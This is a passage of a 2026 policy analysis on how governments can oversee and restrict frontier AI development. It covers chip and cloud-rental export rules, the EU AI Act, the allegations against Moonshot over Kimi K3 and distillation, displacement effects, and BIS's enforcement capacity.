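| DeepSeek | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Mistral | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Reached |
| Small team modifying open weights | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

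Google trains mainly on chips it designed, in data centres it owns, so no outside data-centre owner can report its activity to an agency. Export law applies to its chips only when it sends them abroad. Requiring a licence for access to its models would badly disrupt Google because its main AI laboratory is in London, but no court has tested the power to require one. Google could give up its Pentagon agreement without losing much. Few events at Google DeepMind are material to a company as large as Alphabet.

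Anthropic has to tell investors much more about its models than Alphabet does. OpenAI would get "Partly" for securities disclosure until it lists its shares. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their computing, so the chip rules apply to the cloud companies they rent from. If Congress made cloud companies report American customers too, the third column would change to "Reached" for Anthropic and OpenAI but stay "No" for Google.

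Moonshot has relied on chips in other countries, so the rental rule affects it most. Chip licences are rated "Partly" because Moonshot allegedly obtained servers despite them, and tracking would not cover chips already in China. Chinese regulators check public chatbots mainly for banned content. The EU could claim authority over a Chinese model on sale in Europe, but would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets there.

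*Where Are They Now*, by eyeonchina, reports that DeepSeek's V4 completed a move from American hardware to an all-Chinese system in just over a year. As DeepSeek shifts work to Huawei chips, it needs fewer of the chip sellers and rental companies that American rules cover. The rating for chip licences is still "Partly" because BIS also restricts the memory and factory equipment that Chinese chipmakers need.

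Mistral can buy American chips without a licence, and the EU's AI Act covers it fully. A state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi has no duties under the act unless it offers a model in Europe, and it can buy chips freely only while the American exemption for approved Emirati companies lasts. The United States therefore has more influence over the Abu Dhabi laboratory than over Mistral.

The small team could be four people in Ohio who download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and retrain it slightly. At four bits per parameter, a format Chan notes Moonshot used for an earlier model, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes. Two rented servers with eight H200s each could hold that, and they have about 2% of the computing power that triggers the rental rule for Chinese customers. California counts only the computing a developer itself uses for training. The EU's guidelines generally treat someone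 who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training computing. Purchasing conditions would apply to the team only if it sold something to the government.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). On July 16 it unveiled Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Fable.

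On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. His post, quoted in *White House* (Stan, 2026), said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line. He also said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He published no evidence for these claims.

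The claims differ legally because anyone who supplied the servers to Moonshot needed a licence, while using chips in Thailand over a network was generally legal in July, four months before the rental rule. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, according to The Next Web. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies use chips abroad.

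The alleged distillation can explain only part of K3's quality. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June and again from July 1, so Moonshot had about 18 days with it before unveiling K3. That was long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but probably too short to shape the main run of such a large model. Moonshot could have copied earlier Claude models for longer.

Two days before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied distillation in an interview with state media, according to Egypt Independent. His denial did not address the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign companies, would be "on the table", according to Noqta (2026). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by the Center for Security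 and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries distil models.

More evidence about the chips appeared in November. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers that Bloomberg obtained. They record an August deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China, for $64.8 million. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcohol. Moonshot disputes the papers and denies any business relationship with the owner. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence.

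If the papers are accurate, Moonshot agreed to pay about four and a half times the American rate. The licence requirement would then have raised Moonshot's costs without preventing it from getting the chips.

The rental rule seems to have had a quicker effect. In early November, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week BIS announced the rule.

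Unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad. Doubling the interval would raise the average age of its best model from three months to six, putting Moonshot about three months further behind on average and up to six months behind just before a release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

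These estimates probably overstate the rule's effect, because BIS can still grant licences and Moonshot can still rent small amounts of computing. Moonshot may also play down the harm to reassure investors before it lists its shares in Hong Kong, which it plans to do early next year, while opponents of the rule may exaggerate the harm to strengthen their case.

### Open weights after release

Companies can retrain open-weight models for their own needs, as DW notes, and no government can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on July 27, five days after Kratsios's post, so a sanction would have had to come within those five days to affect the release. Even then, Washington would have needed cooperation from Moonshot or Beijing.

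American companies already build on these models. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash gives routine work to another. Stanford HAI describes Chinese open-weight models as "unavoidable" in global competition. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American companies from buying its services, but would not remove the weights already on those companies' servers.

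State laws require large American developers to have a safety framework and risk assessments before they publish a model, though no state can forbid the release. For a Chinese developer, American officials can act only on the chips. After release, the government can still refuse to buy products that contain the model, but that affects only the government's own use.

### Copying a model through its answers

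Distillation doesn't move the original model's weights, and it can take so few questions that the person asking them looks much like any other customer. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

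None of the seven triggers applies well to distillation, which is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors. Chip and rental rules miss it because the copier needs an account with the American developer, and the chips running the model belong to that developer's supplier. The June licence requirement for Fable cut off every foreign account, but it cut off every honest customer too.

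Washington has mostly responded with accusations and threats. A White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In July, Commerce officials raised the issue in Chengdu with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

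One punishment Bessent mentioned, putting Moonshot on the Entity List, would restrict the goods and technology it can receive. That might not stop Moonshot from using Claude, because lawyers dispute whether answering a prompt is an export. The other, Treasury sanctions, could forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot at all, including selling it an account, but a company could still sign up under another name.

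American developers have probably done more than the government so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, around April 2026, according to Fudan University. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has delayed its next flagship model, which it had planned to release in November. The Business Times reports that stronger safeguards against distillation were one reason, and that the new computing restrictions could push the release into 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model, which it says matches models about three times the size.

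An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Z.AI's delay shows that distillation matters to at least one company, though the smaller model suggests that Z.AI can also improve without it.

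CNAS (2026) argues that the government should act soon, because each American model that Chinese developers distil gives them lasting gains just as AI begins to speed up its own development. The government could require American developers to identify foreign customers who buy large numbers of answers, a rule modelled on the 2024 proposal for cloud companies. The emergency powers behind that proposal might also authorise this rule, since the customers are foreign, but their exemption for "informational materials" would invite a lawsuit.

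A general ban would be harder to defend because Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The US government would need to explain why that is acceptable but Moonshot's alleged use of Fable is not, presumably by pointing to the developers' terms and to concealment.

### Where activity goes when a route closes

Tang and Tran (2026) predicted in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that closing one source of computing would increase demand for others. Chinese companies might buy more chips, including smuggled ones, if Washington tightened cloud access, and might rent less cloud computing if it let them buy more H200s. The February 2026 memo, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, drew on discussions with policy and industry experts.

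The 2025 evidence partly supports them. The $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced to China arrived after Washington tightened its controls, but smuggling was already common in 2024, so some of that trade would have happened anyway. The growth of rentals is clearer evidence, because Chinese companies turned to renting when they could not import the best chips.

The November 2026 rule is too recent for a full test, but three early signs are useful.

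- Moonshot's search in Europe began before BIS announced the rule, so it is not a response to it. The rule also applies to data centres in Europe, which makes moving there a poor way out.
- Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reports. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.
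- Banks suspended $500 million of credit for a data-centre project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says*.

If American developers rent the computers that Chinese companies stop renting, the rule will have moved computing power from developers it covers to developers that no rental rule covers. That may suit a government trying to slow China, but it would not help one trying to monitor frontier training.

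Moonshot's expected delay is evidence that companies cannot easily replace what they lose. A company that could switch to smuggled or Chinese chips at the same price would not expect its release schedule to double in length. The Qingyang deal suggests how expensive the next-best option may be.

Other changes only look like displacement. DeepSeek's move to Chinese hardware followed American restrictions, but Beijing was also pushing companies to switch. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing sometimes approves imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys Chinese ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Distillation was already common before the latest rules, and Chinese researchers would use it even if they had plenty of chips because it saves money.

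Customers can also split their work to stay below a limit. Some of the experts who advised Tang and Tran thought that if a customer could divide a job across ten clusters, regulators would need to set the limit at a tenth of the size of the job they wanted to catch. A lower limit makes splitting harder but brings more ordinary customers under scrutiny. To detect coordinated rentals, a cloud company would have to compare payments, timing and usage across accounts, including those of universities and start-ups.

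### What BIS can enforce

BIS runs three of the seven triggers and would run a fourth, chip tracking, if Congress passes it. Another BIS rule would therefore add less coverage in practice than in law, because the same officials have to read applications, trace owners and investigate suspects.

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, which senators said was 10.5% of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That implies a budget of about $190 million for controls on thousands of products, including AI chips. Anthropic pays SpaceX the same amount for about five days' use of Colossus 1. The withheld $20 million was less than a third of the rent that the Qingyang papers record for 32 servers.

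BIS has since raised penalties and reduced its help for companies. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an agency that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Higher penalties make large companies careful, and Nvidia's decision to halt server shipments to four countries may be an example. They do little to deter a shell company, which its owners can abandon. An honest operator in Malaysia with no one to ask about the rules may stop selling.

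Former Commerce officials have made the more serious allegation that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. If true, extra money would not be enough, because BIS already had evidence that it did not use.

The November rule has increased BIS's workload by requiring it to decide applications for five more countries, review data centres with Chinese customers before the February deadline, and read reports from American companies building abroad. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing those five. The rule also does not specify how BIS will judge whether enforcement is succeeding, so Congress will find it hard to decide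 how many officials BIS needs.

### Choosing a pair

A government with limited staff and political support may be able to use only two triggers well, and the best pair depends on its aim. The percentages below are upper limits from the earlier estimate of who uses frontier computing.

| Aim | Pair | Most it could cover | Staff it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| See training | AI developer laws and rental licences | 78% of frontier computing | State offices, the EU's AI Office, BIS licensing officers |
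| Block a release | Licence for model access and the EU AI Act | Five American developers abroad; every seller within the EU | CAISI, the EU's AI Office |
| Slow China | Chip licences and rental licences | About four-fifths of Chinese companies' computing | BIS licensing officers and investigators in Asia |

Developer laws give the government a view of training at the five American companies, which use 67% of the computing, and rental licences could add up to 11 percentage points. Securities disclosure would add no new developers, because those that report to the SEC already come under the state laws. It would add useful facts about spending at almost no extra cost to the government, so it makes a good third choice.

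The 78% is what the triggers would reach in law. Officials would see much less, because they would rely on what developers and data-centre operators report. Hiring people who can check a safety test would improve oversight more than adding a third law. Developers would have to pay to prepare better records and trust officials with commercial secrets.

Only the licence for model access has so far blocked the release of a major American model. A government could use it again immediately, but a court might reject it, and once developers can check users' nationality, it would block access only for foreign users. The EU AI Act has a firmer legal basis and also covers Mistral and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. However, it can block a release only within the EU, and the US government does not control when the EU uses it.

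The June shutdown shows a drawback of this pair, because it gave Anthropic's customers a reason to look for Chinese alternatives. The decision to block also depends on a few technical staff, about 30 at CAISI and 40 working on safety at the AI Office when Agence Europe counted them. An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's would give the American government a clearer power than the letter does, and would also cover American users.

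To slow China, chip licences could be paired with either rental licences or chip tracking. Rental licences could cover up to 11 points of frontier computing, and about 4 in practice. Tracking could at best have prevented the smuggling that accounts for about 7 points, and would do much less if SemiAnalysis is right that most smuggled chips start with a sale inside the United States. Rental licences are the better choice now because they are already law and companies have changed their plans in response.

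Nvidia and data centres in Asia would lose business, and Huawei would probably grow faster. Chinese companies that lose rented computing will also have more reason to buy smuggled chips, so BIS would need investigators as well as licensing officers. If smuggling grows after February, tracking would become the more valuable addition. Tang and Tran's experts thought rough location checks could help decide which chips to investigate first. That would help an agency of BIS's size more than another list of prohibited buyers.
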